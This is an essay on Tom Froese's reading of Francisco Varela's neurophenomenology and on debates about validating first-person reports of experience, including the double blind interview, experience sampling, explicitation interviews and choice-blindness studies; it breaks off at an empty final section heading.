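# Tom Froese on neurophenomenology and first-person methods in consciousness science

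## Varela's path from cybernetics to phenomenology, as Froese reads it

Neurophenomenology is a research programme in the science of consciousness that pairs disciplined descriptions of experience with measurements of the brain and body, using each to correct the other. The Chilean biologist Francisco Varela (1946–2001) launched it in 1996. Tom Froese, a cognitive scientist at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology in Japan, works in Varela's tradition. For more than a decade he has returned repeatedly to two questions Varela left open: how descriptions of experience can become reliable scientific evidence, and whether experience has its own effect on what the body does.

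Lived experience is what it is like for someone to undergo something, and nobody can observe another person's directly. Researchers depend on reports, which can be wrong because people forget, guess, and fill gaps with what they suppose must have happened. Varela (1996), in *Neurophenomenology*, noted that new ways of measuring brain activity had already pushed researchers to ask what a subject's report expresses and whether they could take it at face value.

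A patient who attends to a toothache and describes it is using a first-person method. If a dentist trained in interviewing helps by asking when the pain started, whether it throbs or stabs, and what happened just before, that is a second-person method. A third-person method collects what any observer could record, such as the patient's pulse, the flinch when the probe touches the tooth, or an X-ray, which can show a cavity but not whether the pain throbs.

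### From autopoiesis to neurophenomenology

Varela first made his name with work on the organisation of living things. In the 1970s he and his mentor Humberto Maturana developed the concept of autopoiesis, or self-production. A cell makes itself, unlike a car factory, which makes cars. In *Life and mind* (2004), the philosopher Evan Thompson, Varela's collaborator for many years, writes that a system is autopoietic if a boundary encloses a network of molecular reactions, and the network produces and regenerates both itself and the boundary. In a cell, the boundary is the membrane, which holds together the reactions that build it.

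Varela later drew a claim about minds from this. Bacteria tumble about until they find a direction in which the concentration of sugar rises, then swim that way. Sucrose is a real molecule whatever the bacteria do, but, as Thompson points out, it is food only for an organism whose metabolism can use it. By keeping itself alive, the organism gives parts of its surroundings a significance they would not have from their chemistry alone. Varela called this activity sense-making, and it became a central idea of the enactive approach, the view that a mind is the activity by which a living body makes sense of its world rather than the processing of inner representations.

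The other half of Varela's early work came from cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems. An engineer can describe a thermostat without including herself, but someone who describes how observers come to know their world must include herself, because she is one of them. In 1974, as Bernard Scott recounts in *Second-order cybernetics*, the physicist Heinz von Foerster distinguished first-order cybernetics, which deals with observed systems, from second-order cybernetics, which deals with observing systems. Von Foerster writes in *Ethics and Second-order Cybernetics* that a cybernetician who enters his own domain "has to account for his or her own activity".

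Froese (2010), in *From Cybernetics to Second-Order Cybernetics*, traces this shift from Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow in the early wave, through W. Ross Ashby at its culmination, to von Foerster. He argues that two traditions emerged when cybernetics broke up as a field. One led through symbolic AI to modern cognitive science, and the other led through second-order cybernetics to the enactive approach, which opposes the computational mainstream. Froese adds that cognitive science neglected the part of cybernetics that was already tending towards the second-order view.

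Varela tried to apply the second-order style of thought to mind and body in a 1976 essay, "Not One, Not Two". He had presented it at a conference whose participants included von Foerster and the anthropologist Gregory Bateson. As *The Tangled Dialectic of Body and Consciousness* (Bitbol, 2021) explains, Varela took pairs that people usually treat as opposites and redescribed each as two levels of one process. Mind emerges from the interactions of many bodies, and in turn guides what those bodies do. The scheme defines experience as "the subject side of the computations in a conversational pattern". Bitbol thinks this definition fails because anyone who draws up such a scheme is already having experience, and he thinks Varela saw the problem at once. Varela ends the essay by remarking that healing the split between mind and body would take a change in experience as much as a change in understanding.

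Thompson and Varela began writing *The Embodied Mind* in 1986, and it appeared in 1991 with the psychologist Eleanor Rosch as third author. It argues that mind and world take shape together through a history of bodily activity. Colour is one of its main examples. Species with different senses and movements live among different colours, and no list of colours fixed in advance covers them all. Thompson thinks readers absorbed this part but missed the book's central theme, a back-and-forth between scientific research on the mind and disciplined study of lived experience. Without that exchange, a scientist may conclude that the self is an illusion but live exactly as before, unable to stop experiencing what her theory denies.

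In the 1996 paper, Varela turned that back-and-forth into a programme for neuroscience. The philosopher David Chalmers had recently named the "hard problem" of why physical processes come with any experience at all. Varela agreed that experience does not reduce to anything else, but denied that an extra theoretical ingredient would close the gap. He proposed a method instead, in which researchers would take up phenomenology, the disciplined description of how things appear in experience, in the tradition of Edmund Husserl and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, and would treat its results and those of cognitive science as "mutual constraints".

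First-person descriptions and brain recordings have to constrain each other. Suppose volunteers wait for a signal, and their careful descriptions reveal two distinct ways of being ready where the experimenter had assumed one. She can then sort her brain recordings accordingly and look for a difference that averaging had hidden. If the recordings change a second before anything the volunteers mentioned, the interviewer has a reason to go back and ask about that second. Varela wanted first-person accounts to be used in judging whether a neurobiological proposal is right, as well as in suggesting new ones.

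That relies heavily on the accounts. The linguist Ray Jackendoff had also said that insights into experience should constrain theories of the mind, and hoped that people would settle disagreements "in an atmosphere of mutual trust". Varela was scathing about this and asked for "a strict method". Yet he answered the philosopher Daniel Dennett rather lightly. When Dennett objected that phenomenology had never found a method everyone could agree on, Varela replied that nobody demands universal agreement on Darwinism either. That is true, but biologists who disagree about natural selection can turn to fossils and breeding experiments. Two people who disagree about what one of them felt have much less evidence to turn to, and the double blind interview that Froese and two colleagues proposed in 2011 was an attempt to provide some.

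### Froese's case for continuity

Froese (2011), in *From Second-order Cybernetics to Enactive Cognitive Science*, argues that Varela's turn from epistemology (the theory of knowledge) to phenomenology was a natural progression, and that many of his later ideas were already implicit in his earlier work. Someone who knows only the books on autopoiesis, or only the papers on experience, could miss this continuity.

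The argument starts from self-reference. A cell produces itself, and an observer who studies observers is studying herself. In his cybernetic period, Varela looked for an epistemological foundation for this circularity. But if every description depends on whoever gives it, so does any theory of the observer, and so would any further theory meant to support it. Thompson (2017), in *Enaction Without Hagiography*, describes this problem as a gap between the embodied agent in a scientific model and the living person who makes the model and recognises herself in it. A better account of the agent does not explain the person's act of modelling.

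People have their own experience before they have any theory about it, so Varela devoted his final efforts to what Froese calls a pragmatic phenomenological foundation. It is pragmatic because it is something people do. They learn to examine concrete experience carefully, and what they find can then refine the theoretical concepts of life, mind and sociality that they started with.

This makes Varela's turn to phenomenology understandable but not inevitable. Von Foerster started from the same self-reference and arrived at radical constructivism, the view that people construct the reality they know. In 1973 he wrote that "the environment as we perceive it is our invention". Something besides cybernetics must therefore have led Varela to phenomenology.

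In *The pragmatics, embodiment, and efficacy of lived experience*, Froese and Sykes (2023) discuss "The Obvious", an undated two-page typescript from Varela's family papers. Amy Cohen-Varela shared it with them, and they date it to around the time of Varela's 1976 essay. In the typescript, Varela credits continental philosophy with noticing that human life finds itself in "already a given world", a familiar background that people stop seeing because they are used to it. He then turns to the Zen teacher Shunryu Suzuki, whose phrase "not two, and not one" inspired the title of the 1976 essay. Varela describes sitting meditation as "an unnatural act, contrary to the habituating nervous system", in which one repeatedly wakes up to what was there all along.

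Froese and Sykes set this against von Foerster's sentence and Bateson's 1971 claim that mind is immanent and not transcendent. One camp in cognitive science held that the mind contains a copy of external reality, while the constructivists held that the mind projects reality. Both views start inside the head, whereas Varela, in the fragment, starts in a world that people already share. Froese and Sykes suggest that so little of this reached print because he adapted what he said to his audience. In an early interview he compared himself to a medieval bard, invited to sing and then sent on to the next town. They think he emphasised personal transformation to the cyberneticians because attacking their assumptions directly would have got nowhere.

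If the dating is right, the fragment is good evidence that Varela was thinking about phenomenology and Zen early on. It is weaker evidence of motive, because a two-page typescript can go unpublished for many reasons, and Froese and Sykes themselves waver between strategy and outside resistance. The contrast with von Foerster is more convincing than the one with Bateson, who, in the essay they quote, locates mind in the whole circuit of a man, an axe and the tree he is felling, not just in the man's head.

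### Did Varela want a foundation at all?

Other close readers of Varela would object to the word "foundation". Vörös and Riegler (2017), in *A Plea for not Watering Down the Unseemly*, list anti-foundationalism and a "middle way" anti-realism among the main dimensions of his thought, and complain that his successors ignored or diluted both. Vörös and Bitbol (2017), in *Enacting Enaction*, say the term "enaction" was meant to evoke groundlessness, an unending movement between living through experience and searching for stable concepts within it. Without this groundlessness, they argue, enaction becomes one more naturalistic theory of knowledge.

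Part of this disagreement is over the word "foundation", which can mean a fixed base or a starting point that one returns to. Froese's "pragmatic" foundation seems to be the second kind, since a practice can always go further and revise its own results. Thompson, who co-wrote the 1991 book, says that "enaction" expressed the realisation that cognition and experience have no ground beyond their own history of embodied action. A practice of examining experience is compatible with that view.

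The disagreement about reality is harder to resolve. On Bitbol's reading, mutual constraints hold between two sets of phenomena, rather than between an inner realm and an outer one. One set is objectified and includes brain recordings, the other is the broader field of what people immediately live through, and researchers meet both within experience. Theory then no longer has to explain how matter gives rise to consciousness. Bitbol and Antonova (2016) say in *On the Too Often Overlooked Radicality of Neurophenomenology* that the original programme called for a change in our own being that would dispel even the sense that there is a problem to solve. Froese and Sykes, by contrast, want to leave room for explanations in which the world plays a part. They concede in a footnote that other enactivists disagree, and liken radical constructivism to psychologism, the nineteenth-century doctrine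 that phenomenology set out to overcome.

However, Froese does not fully hold the opposite view. *Epistemological Odyssey* (2016), which he co-wrote with Vörös and Riegler, presents the original enactive framework as a search for a middle way between realism and idealism, and finds many later versions less radical than claimed.

"The Obvious" cannot settle this, because a world can be "given" in the sense of familiar without existing in finished form apart from any observer. *The Embodied Mind* (1991) explicitly rejects a "pregiven" world. Thompson (2025) maintains that position in *Enaction as the bringing forth of worlds*, where he treats the objects of perception as stable patterns in the interaction between an animal and its environment, neither ready-made in the world nor projected from within. If Varela thought the same, Froese and Sykes are right to separate him from von Foerster's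 "invention", and Vörös and Bitbol are right that he was not an ordinary realist. But the book is weak evidence for Varela's private opinion because, as Thompson points out, it had three authors, and Rosch drafted one of the passages that Vörös and Bitbol quote.

### Pragmatics, embodiment, efficacy

Out of this history Froese and Sykes extract three tenets that they take to define neurophenomenology.

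Pragmatics is a methodological tenet that requires researchers to investigate lived experience in practice, with tools suited to it, and as systematically and rigorously as they investigate brain activity. For the toothache, this means getting a careful description of the pain as well as a rating from one to ten. Someone who thinks that pain never causes anything could readily accept this tenet.

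Embodiment requires researchers to make sense of brain activity as the activity of a living organism in constant interaction with the world. A recording of the patient's brain would therefore need to be combined with records of her breathing, heartbeat and grip on the chair, and of what the dentist is doing. Varela discusses this less in the 1996 paper than in his other writings, though he does call there for a consideration of "embodiment as lived experience". A sceptic about consciousness could accept the requirement too, since one can describe every loop between brain, body and dentist without mentioning how anything feels.

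That sceptic has to reject the tenet of efficacy, which requires researchers to grant that an agent's lived experience, as she makes sense of her situation, affects brain and body activity in its own right. On this view, the patient grips the chair partly because it hurts, and not only because of the accompanying nerve activity. Even an exact correlation between her description and her brain recording would not establish this, since one would expect the same correlation if the pain were a by-product with no effects. In 1996 Varela complained that cognitive science had made consciousness look causally irrelevant, and cited Jackendoff's conclusion that it "is not good for anything". The fragment on meditation, where a way of attending works against a habit of the nervous system, already leans towards efficacy. But Froese and Sykes acknowledge that Varela never made it a separate line of research,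 so this third tenet is as much their reconstruction as his doctrine. It also depends on the dispute over how to read him. If Bitbol is right that observers constitute the brain, as an object of study, within experience, then asking what experience does to the brain already assumes a relation between the two that Varela was trying to get away from.

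## How to test whether a description of experience is accurate

Descriptions of experience can correct theories of the brain only if someone can tell accurate descriptions from inaccurate ones. One approach has been to apply first-person methods to themselves, for instance by asking people to describe what they do when they describe an experience. Froese, Gould and Barrett note in *Re-Viewing from Within* that this will be familiar to anyone who knows second-order cybernetics. The approach is limited because, if interviewers and interviewees all tend to fill gaps in memory with plausible detail, they will also do so when describing how they describe an experience.

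Froese, Gould and Seth (2011), in *Validating and calibrating first- and second-person methods in the science of consciousness*, proposed testing accuracy by having people describe something the experimenter has an exact record of, such as a screenful of letters. The experimenter would count how much more of it they recall with an interviewer's help. The proposal was meant for two existing methods whose practitioners disagree about what memory can recover.

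### Two ways to interview someone about a moment

Russell Hurlburt, a psychologist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, developed Descriptive Experience Sampling. In *Descriptive Experience Sampling*, Heavey, Hurlburt and Lefforge (2010) describe how a volunteer carries a beeper through an ordinary day. It goes off at random, and each time she jots down what she was experiencing. She collects about six such moments, and an investigator interviews her about them within 24 hours. She then goes out with the beeper again.

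In *Descriptive Experience Sampling, the Explicitation Interview, and Pristine Experience*, his reply to the 2011 proposal, Hurlburt describes a volunteer he calls Nathan. At 7:46:03 one evening, Nathan was at the kitchen table looking at an advertisement for a wristwatch. A few seconds earlier he had told himself, in inner speech, that his father had the same watch but nicer. The advertised watch had a leather band, and his father's had a steel one. When the beep came, he was still thinking that his father's was nicer, but no longer in words. He was also seeing the watch on the page with an imagined steel band. His mother was cooking and the television was on, but he was not seeing or hearing either.

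Hurlburt calls this "pristine experience", meaning whatever a person is directly aware of before anyone disturbs it by asking. He estimates that Nathan has about 20,000 such moments a day and quickly forgets most of them, so Nathan has to make his notes soon after the beep. Bass-Krueger, Wiedemann and Demšar (2024), in *Comparing Two Methods for Exploring Consciousness*, explain that the interviewers are sceptical and take "maybe" and "sort of" as signs that someone is not describing direct experience. The interviewers also discard the first day's reports. Nathan had assumed that everybody talks to themselves nearly all the time, and his first-day reports suggested that he did, but his later samples did not support this.

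The French psychologist Pierre Vermersch developed the explicitation interview in the late 1970s to find out how people solve problems, and Claire Petitmengin later adapted it for research on consciousness. Olivares, Vargas and colleagues (2015) divide it into four steps in *Neurophenomenology revisited*. First, the interviewer and the interviewee choose a single occasion to discuss. Second, the interviewer asks where the interviewee was and what was around her, until she seems to be reliving it. Third, the interviewer asks how the experience unfolded over time. Fourth, the interviewer asks about the detail of each phase, such as where a mental image seemed to be and how large it was. The interviewer tries to ask about the structure of the experience without suggesting any content.

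Hurlburt quotes Petitmengin's example of the first thought you had on waking this morning. You did not try to memorise it, but she thinks you can recover it by imagining yourself back in bed, with the sound of the alarm clock and the position of your body. Researchers in this tradition call such a thought pre-reflective, meaning that you lived through it without noticing it or putting it into words. Hurlburt thinks it has probably gone for good. He thinks the apparent memory is a reconstruction from inferences and background beliefs, and that dwelling on the alarm clock invites more reconstruction.

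Hurlburt quotes Froese, Gould and Seth's statement of the question under debate: "Can past pre-reflectively lived experience be re-lived reflectively in the present?" He objects to calling this a dispute, comparing the two methods to a hammer and a screwdriver. He says sampling tries to make what a person already noticed rememberable, while explicitation tries to bring out what she did not notice. This describes the two aims fairly, but he and Petitmengin still give opposite answers about the first thought of the morning, and they cannot both be right.

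### The double blind interview

The task comes from George Sperling, who in 1960 flashed arrays of letters at people for about 50 milliseconds. When shown twelve letters, they could name about four, though they insisted that they had seen more. Sperling sounded a tone just after the letters vanished, and its pitch indicated which of the three rows to report. People could now name about three of the four letters in that row. Since they could not know the row in advance, about nine of the twelve letters must have been available to them when the tone sounded. The tone hardly helped if it came a second late.

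Froese (2013), in *Interactively guided introspection is getting science closer to an effective consciousness meter*, names this experiment as one of the main sources of the belief that introspection is too limited to rely on. The double blind interview would find out whether a trained interviewer can get some of the lost letters back. In a passage that Olivares and colleagues quote, Froese describes the procedure. A participant briefly sees a crowded display and reports what she can, about four items. An interviewer then helps her to recall more. Ideally he has not seen the display himself, so he cannot hint at the answers even by accident. (The participant has seen it, so the name is only loosely borrowed from drug trials.)

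Froese, Gould and Seth wanted the resulting score published alongside verbal reports of lived experience, so that readers could judge the skill behind them. Journals could make this a requirement. The score could measure an interviewer's skill, averaged over many participants, or a participant's skill, averaged over many interviewers.

Here is one simple way to compute it, with invented numbers. Each display has twelve different letters, drawn from the twenty consonants other than Y. Two interviewers, Ruth and Ben, each interview the same three people about new displays. The table shows the total number of letters the three people name.

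| Invented example | Right | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided (same totals in both rounds) | 13 | 2 | 11 |
| After Ruth's interviews | 21 | 4 | 17 |
| After Ben's interviews | 26 | 15 | 11 |

Ben's interviews added 13 correct letters and 13 wrong ones, for a score of zero, which is about what guessing would produce. Once someone has named four of the twelve letters, eight of the sixteen remaining consonants are on the display, so a random guess has an even chance of being right. Ruth's interviews added fewer correct letters, 8, but only 2 wrong ones, for a score of 6, or 2 per person.

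This comparison calibrates particular interviewers by measuring how well they perform against a known standard. Validating the explicitation interview itself would require showing that the method yields true descriptions, and one good interviewer is not enough to show that. It would also require a control group who spend the same half hour trying to remember on their own, since people often recall more on a second attempt without help.

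### From recalled letters to recalled experience

One can reconstruct the argument for the test in five steps:

1. People experience more of a crowded display than they can report unaided.
2. The experimenter knows what was on the display, and so can count right and wrong answers.
3. The interviewer does not know, so the extra correct letters must come from the participant.
4. Extra correct letters show that the participant has regained access to her experience of the display.
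5. Interviewers who achieve this with letters will also achieve it with experiences that leave no record, such as Nathan's thought about the watch.

The proposal's main strengths are its exact record and its uninformed interviewer. Researchers disagree about whether people experience more than they report, a dispute that Mckilliam (2025), in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, lists among the central ones in the field. The philosopher Ned Block takes experiments like Sperling's to show that people are conscious of more than they can report, while Sid Kouider and colleagues suspect that people are mistaken when they say they saw every letter clearly.

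The weakest step in the argument is from recalled letters to recalled experience. Patients with blindsight, which results from damage to the primary visual cortex, can detect, locate and even identify objects that they deny seeing. If something similar happens with a crowded display, an interviewer might help someone guess well from information that never entered her experience. Her score would rise even though her account of what she had experienced was false. Some researchers reply that blindsight patients do see faintly but fail to acknowledge it. If so, their denials are wrong, which is also a problem for anyone who relies on reports.

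A scorer can also mark an accurate description of experience as wrong. Nathan saw a steel band where the advertisement showed a leather one, and he described what he saw. If the advertisement had been the test display, the scorer would have marked "steel band" as an error. The score measures how well people report the display, so it indicates how well they report their experience only when the experience follows the display closely. Arrays of letters are a sensible choice because few people embellish them, but that also makes them unlike most of what phenomenologists study.

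Froese can still reasonably defend the test as a way to catch failures. The 2011 paper, as Hurlburt quotes it, calls it only "a first step toward an objective measure". If Ben's interviewees report fifteen letters that were never there, readers have some reason to distrust his interviews about grief or meditation as well. A high score is weaker evidence that those interviews are accurate. Experimenters could ask participants whether they remember seeing each letter or are guessing, but nobody can check those reports either.

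A failure to recall more letters would also be hard to interpret. In Sperling's experiment, participants could no longer report the extra letters after about a second, and an interview takes many minutes. If guided recall produced no gain, the letters might already have gone from memory, so the result would be little evidence about whether an interview can help someone recall a pang of jealousy from yesterday.

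### Hurlburt's objections

Hurlburt "wholeheartedly" agrees that descriptions need checking, but he considers the double blind interview a false start and gives six overlapping reasons. Two concern what the display leaves out. It lasts fifty milliseconds, which is probably too short for Nathan to add a steel band to anything. It also shows him only letters, whereas at the kitchen table he picked out the watch from among the television, the cooking, the pressure of his collar and much else. Hurlburt thinks people create their experience by selecting and combining in this way.

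Froese could reply that a longer and busier scene would address much of this. A researcher might film whatever is in front of a volunteer all day and score her descriptions of beeped moments against the film. But the film would show a leather band. The more a test allows for what people add to a scene, the less a researcher can check against any record of it, and I do not see how a better-designed display would solve that problem.

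Three more of Hurlburt's reasons are about artificiality. The situation is unnatural, Nathan has had a lifetime's practice with magazines and almost none with flashed letters, and the letters mean nothing to him. Artificiality alone is not decisive, because an optician's chart is meaningless too, and people who read it well also tend to read road signs well. But that can be checked by testing them on road signs, whereas nobody has a comparable way to check whether skill at recalling letters carries over to recalling feelings.

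Hurlburt's remaining reason is that the test rewards people for recalling as many trivial details as possible, while sampling deliberately seeks a few salient ones. Scoring the share of a person's claims that are correct would fix this, since a volunteer who named three letters and got all three right would do very well.

Hurlburt also complains that Froese, Gould and Seth blur the differences between validating a method, certifying an interviewer and validating a particular result. He thinks sampling can't be validated, just as a Stradivarius can't, because so much depends on the player. This seems hasty, because one can have the same players try several violins behind a screen to find out which sound better on average, and one can compare two interview methods by having the same interviewers use both.

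He is more hopeful about certifying interviewers. An observer can watch whether an interviewer keeps to the moment of the beep and keeps her own concepts out of it, much as people can judge violinists' tone fairly well from a silent video. An earlier draft of the 2011 paper had suggested something similar. Hurlburt fears that guild politics and money would soon spoil any formal scheme. The comparison also has a more basic problem. People can judge a silent violinist only because someone has listened to violinists and learned which bowing goes with which tone, and nobody has yet checked which ways of interviewing go with accurate descriptions. The double blind interview is one of the few proposals for doing so.

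Hurlburt most wants to see particular results tested. In two studies, he and his colleagues used sampling and concluded that women with bulimia nervosa often have fragmented inner experience. He would like other researchers, kept isolated from the interviewers, to test such findings by other means. Froese can accept all of this. Hurlburt's request for outside tests does not fit the summary by Olivares and colleagues, who say he holds that only internal coherence can validate sampling.

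### Authenticity and coherence

Coherence matters much more to Petitmengin and the philosopher Michel Bitbol, who replied to Froese, Gould and Seth in "Let's trust the (skilled) subject!". They had argued in 2009 that the validity of a first-person description lies in its authenticity and coherence. A description is authentic, roughly, if the person is in touch with the experience as she describes it and isn't relying on general beliefs, and coherent if its parts are consistent with each other. Olivares and colleagues report that Petitmengin and Bitbol had reservations about judging interviews by external performance.

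In practice, interviewers look for signs that the interviewee is in contact with the past episode. Bass-Krueger and colleagues mention an unfocused gaze and slower speech. They add that Petitmengin also checks a description against the researcher's own experience, and has called this the "kingpin of all validation". Hurlburt considers this check harmful because one person's experience may differ radically from another's. For example, a researcher who never sees imaginary watchbands might have persuaded Nathan that he hadn't seen one either.

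One philosophical argument against external standards is that nobody can put a past experience next to its description and compare the two. Bitbol and Petitmengin (2013), in *On the possibility and reality of introspection*, set out another, that experience is more certain than physical objects. We see only one side of a chair at a time, so we can be wrong about the rest of it, whereas an immediate experience is just as it appears. They acknowledge that the opposite view is now the common one. Even if the argument holds for an experience while it lasts, a description given the next day could still be wrong.

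Froese's best answer is that sincere people can be wrong. Mckilliam gives the example of Anton syndrome, in which people with profound visual deficits deny having them and make up details of the scene around them. Ordinary false memories can also be vivid and consistent. Someone with an unfocused gaze and slow speech may be absorbed in either remembering or imagining. The double blind interview could at least show whether these signs accompany correct recall, which ought to interest Petitmengin and Bitbol too. Petitmengin later tested guided interviews against an outside record of which photograph people had chosen, an experiment Froese welcomed in his 2013 commentary.

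### Calibration since the proposal

In 2015 Olivares and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet tried the double blind interview, and no trial seems to have appeared since. The most similar studies have had problems. In one, Aleš Oblak interviewed people about their experience during a memory task, stopping them at supposedly random moments by saying "okay". Kaneshiro and Hurlburt (2020) objected that a spoken word starts too gradually, and takes too long to understand, to pick out a single moment.

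Bass-Krueger and colleagues used sampling and Petitmengin's version of the explicitation interview on the same task. Four students listened to short prompts, such as one about children skating on a frozen pond, and imagined each scene. The findings from the two methods overlapped a fair amount, and both included mental images that repeat in a loop like GIFs. But in all five of her sampling reports, a student the researchers call Jelka described seeing the scene from two vantage points at once, as if looking at it from a distance and standing inside it, and the interviews did not bring this out.

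Bass-Krueger, who did the sampling, thinks sampling was the more faithful method here. Wiedemann, who did the interviews, says that her lack of expertise may be to blame, or that the double view may not have been there on those days. They had no outside standard to check against. A double blind interview could not have settled the matter directly, because there is no record of what Jelka imagined, but scores for the two interviewers would have given readers some idea of whom to believe.

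Mckilliam argues that researchers can detect mistakes about experience even without such a record. One objection is that every other measure of consciousness came to be trusted because it agreed with people's reports, so it seems odd to use it to correct them. Another is that when a report and a behavioural measure conflict, choosing either one looks arbitrary. Mckilliam answers both objections by comparing these measures to thermometers. People first trusted thermometers because the readings matched what felt hot or cold. They now trust a thermometer over their own sense of temperature when the best explanation of the disagreement is that their sense is mistaken.

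The same reasoning could apply to mental imagery. When one eye sees a red grid and the other a green one, people see the two colours alternately, and imagining green beforehand makes them more likely to see green first. This effect is almost absent in people who say they have no mental imagery, and their pupils do not respond when they try to imagine bright or dark things. If someone claims vivid imagery but shows none of these effects, and the experimenters can find no fault in their tests, the best explanation may be that she is wrong about her own experience. The evidence is still mixed, however. In one study, people with weak imagery showed the usual pattern when mentally rotating shapes, a task one would expect to depend on imagery.

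A harder case is someone who denies having imagery but shows all its effects. She may be mistaken, or her imagery may be unconscious. Mckilliam suggests looking for a distinct group of people whose imagery is always unconscious, with corresponding differences in cognition or brain activity. If a thorough search finds no such group, she is probably mistaken.

The letters that Ruth's interviewees recovered raise the same puzzle. The interviewees may have seen those letters and forgotten them, or never experienced them at all. To apply Mckilliam's method, researchers would record brain activity while the display is on the screen and look for activity that reliably accompanies letters people say they saw and is missing for letters they did not see. If the letters recovered in the interview had also produced that activity, that would be independent evidence that the participant had experienced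 them.

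## What guided interviews and neurophenomenological studies have shown

An experiment with photographs of faces is the closest anyone has come to a double-blind interview. It builds on a well-known demonstration that people will give reasons for choices they never made.

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to how they reach their decisions. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, a Swedish team, tested this with a card trick. An experimenter showed people two photographs of women's faces, asked which they found more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Sometimes the experimenter secretly handed over the other photograph instead. The team's *Choice Blindness summary* (2011) describes this as a way to "get between" people's decisions and the outcomes.

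Each of the 120 participants made fifteen choices and explained six, three of them while holding a photograph they had not chosen. They noticed 13% of the swaps at once, or 26% counting those they mentioned later. The rest of the time they explained a choice they had not made, which the team called choice blindness. These explanations were about as certain, specific and emotional as explanations of real choices. The team concluded that people who explain a real choice are also describing what they believe they did, which may not be what they did.

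### The face-down photograph

In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with 30 management and engineering students. They followed the Swedish procedure for two of the three swaps. One student, Gaëlle, chose a face in three seconds, was given the photo of the woman she had rejected, and said the eyes had attracted her.

For the third swap, the experimenter gave the photograph back face down and conducted an explicitation interview, lasting 17 to 45 minutes, before the student turned it over. The student had not yet seen the wrong face, so the interview could not have led anyone to abandon a false explanation. One student, Rodolphe, spent seventeen and a half minutes going back over the two seconds in which he had chosen. He described noticing black hair against white skin, then the eyes, then the shape of the jaw.

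Students detected 80% of the swaps after a guided interview and 33% without one. Those totals combine several kinds of detection:

| When the student detected the swap | With guided interview (25 trials) | Without (48 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| On seeing the photograph | 8 (32%) | 5 (10%) |
| Just before or after hearing about the trick, identifying the photograph clearly | 9 (36%) | 4 (8%) |
| Later, with weaker signs of having noticed | 3 (12%) | 7 (15%) |
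| Never | 5 (20%) | 32 (67%) |

The weaker signs were about as common in both conditions, so they do not account for the difference. But fewer than half of the detections after guided interviews came when the student turned the photograph over. Even if we count only immediate detections, the interview tripled the rate, though this is based on thirteen detections in all.

The gain must have come from something that happened during the interview, not from extra attention to the faces at the moment of choosing. Students took an average of 2.9 seconds to choose on trials with a guided interview and 3.5 seconds on the others, and they did not know which choices would lead to an interview. The long delay should, if anything, have made them worse at spotting a swap.

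Petitmengin and colleagues credit the repeated prompts to recall the pictures and the moment of choice. This is plausible, but such prompts don't require an explicitation interview. A friend who said "picture the two faces again" every few minutes might do just as well. No comparison group spent the same time in ordinary conversation or trying to remember on their own. The unguided students also saw the wrong face within seconds, while the guided students first practised remembering the right one.

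The interviewer knew about the swap too, because the same person handled the cards. Petitmengin and colleagues considered using an interviewer who did not know, but decided against it, partly to stay close to the Swedish experiment. They checked that the interviewer had not suggested anything about the faces. They also argue that an interviewer who wanted students to notice the swap would simply conduct the interview more conscientiously. But such an interviewer might also keep going until the student's memory seemed vivid, or watch the student expectantly as she turned the photograph over. The double blind interview would prevent this.

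### Noticing a swap and reporting it

Each student had only one guided interview, always about a swapped photograph, so nobody knows how many would have objected to the right photograph after picturing it from memory for half an hour. Like Ben's interviewees, they might have given more wrong answers along with more right ones. Once the experimenter had explained the trick, students could also easily have guessed that the swap happened in the guided trial. Petitmengin and colleagues give "This was when you asked me a lot of questions" as an example of how students pointed to a photograph.

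Later experiments suggest that how competent the researchers seem affects how often people report swaps. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) had 77 students choose between faces on a computer. For two of the three groups, a fake Windows error interrupted the task, and an actor posing as a researcher came to fix it. Students reported 44% of the next swaps when the actor seemed incompetent, 11% when he seemed competent, and 13% when there was no interruption. In a second experiment, the actor praised or disparaged the laboratory while in the waiting room, and in a third, with 442 people online, only the welcome message differed. Both had a similar effect on reports of the first swap, but the effect faded over later swaps.

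Participants in these experiments had no help remembering. Marchant and colleagues suggest that people get a faint signal that something is wrong but report it only if it passes a threshold, and that this threshold is lower when they expect the experimenter to make mistakes. In the second and third experiments, participants led to expect incompetence also objected slightly more often to photographs that had not been swapped.

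A guided interview could lower the same threshold. After half an hour of hearing that the details of her memory matter, a student has more reason to trust her memory over the card in her hand, and Petitmengin and colleagues themselves think the interview gave students this confidence. Marchant and colleagues found few false alarms (under 5%), so false alarms probably don't explain the whole gain from the guided interviews. But some of the gain may have come from students being more willing to speak up rather than remembering better.

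### Remembering a face and remembering a choice

Petitmengin and colleagues also conclude that the students' descriptions of how they chose were reliable. Some students said they compared noses and mouths as in a spot-the-difference game, or mentally laid one face over the other like tracing paper. Others imagined meeting the woman and noticed how they felt. A student could remember the face perfectly and still be wrong about how they chose it. The interview is meant to help students describe this process, since they had plainly been aware of the faces but not of how they compared them.

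There is some evidence that the descriptions were accurate. Students who described an immediate choice had taken 1.2 seconds on average, compared with 4.5 seconds for those who described difficulty. Students who said they had kept a mental image of one face while looking at the other were also more likely to detect the swap, and it is hard to see why an invented image would predict this. However, the researchers looked for this pattern after they had the results, and very few students failed to detect the swap after an interview. Petitmengin and colleagues suggest that a better test would be to record eye movements and check them against statements such as "I looked at the face on the right first".

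The failures are a problem for the idea that a coherent description must be true. Petitmengin and colleagues examined four descriptions from students who missed the swap, and three were especially rich and consistent. They take this as a sign that the descriptions were authentic and that these students had chosen by feeling rather than by features. That may be right, but a coherent account of choosing a face was little indication of whether the student would recognise it.

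Froese was more enthusiastic in his 2013 commentary, where he wrote that the experiment overturned the choice blindness results and that interactively guided introspection might become the most reliable and exhaustive measure of consciousness. The commentary's title refers to getting closer to an "effective consciousness meter". He added that the protocol needed more fine-tuning, which is an understatement given the missing control group and the interviewer's knowledge of the swaps. "Overturned" is also too strong, because the students without a guided interview missed two thirds of the swaps, much as the Swedish participants had. The experiment does show that people who fail to notice a swap may still have a usable memory of the face they chose.

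### Nine hours with AB

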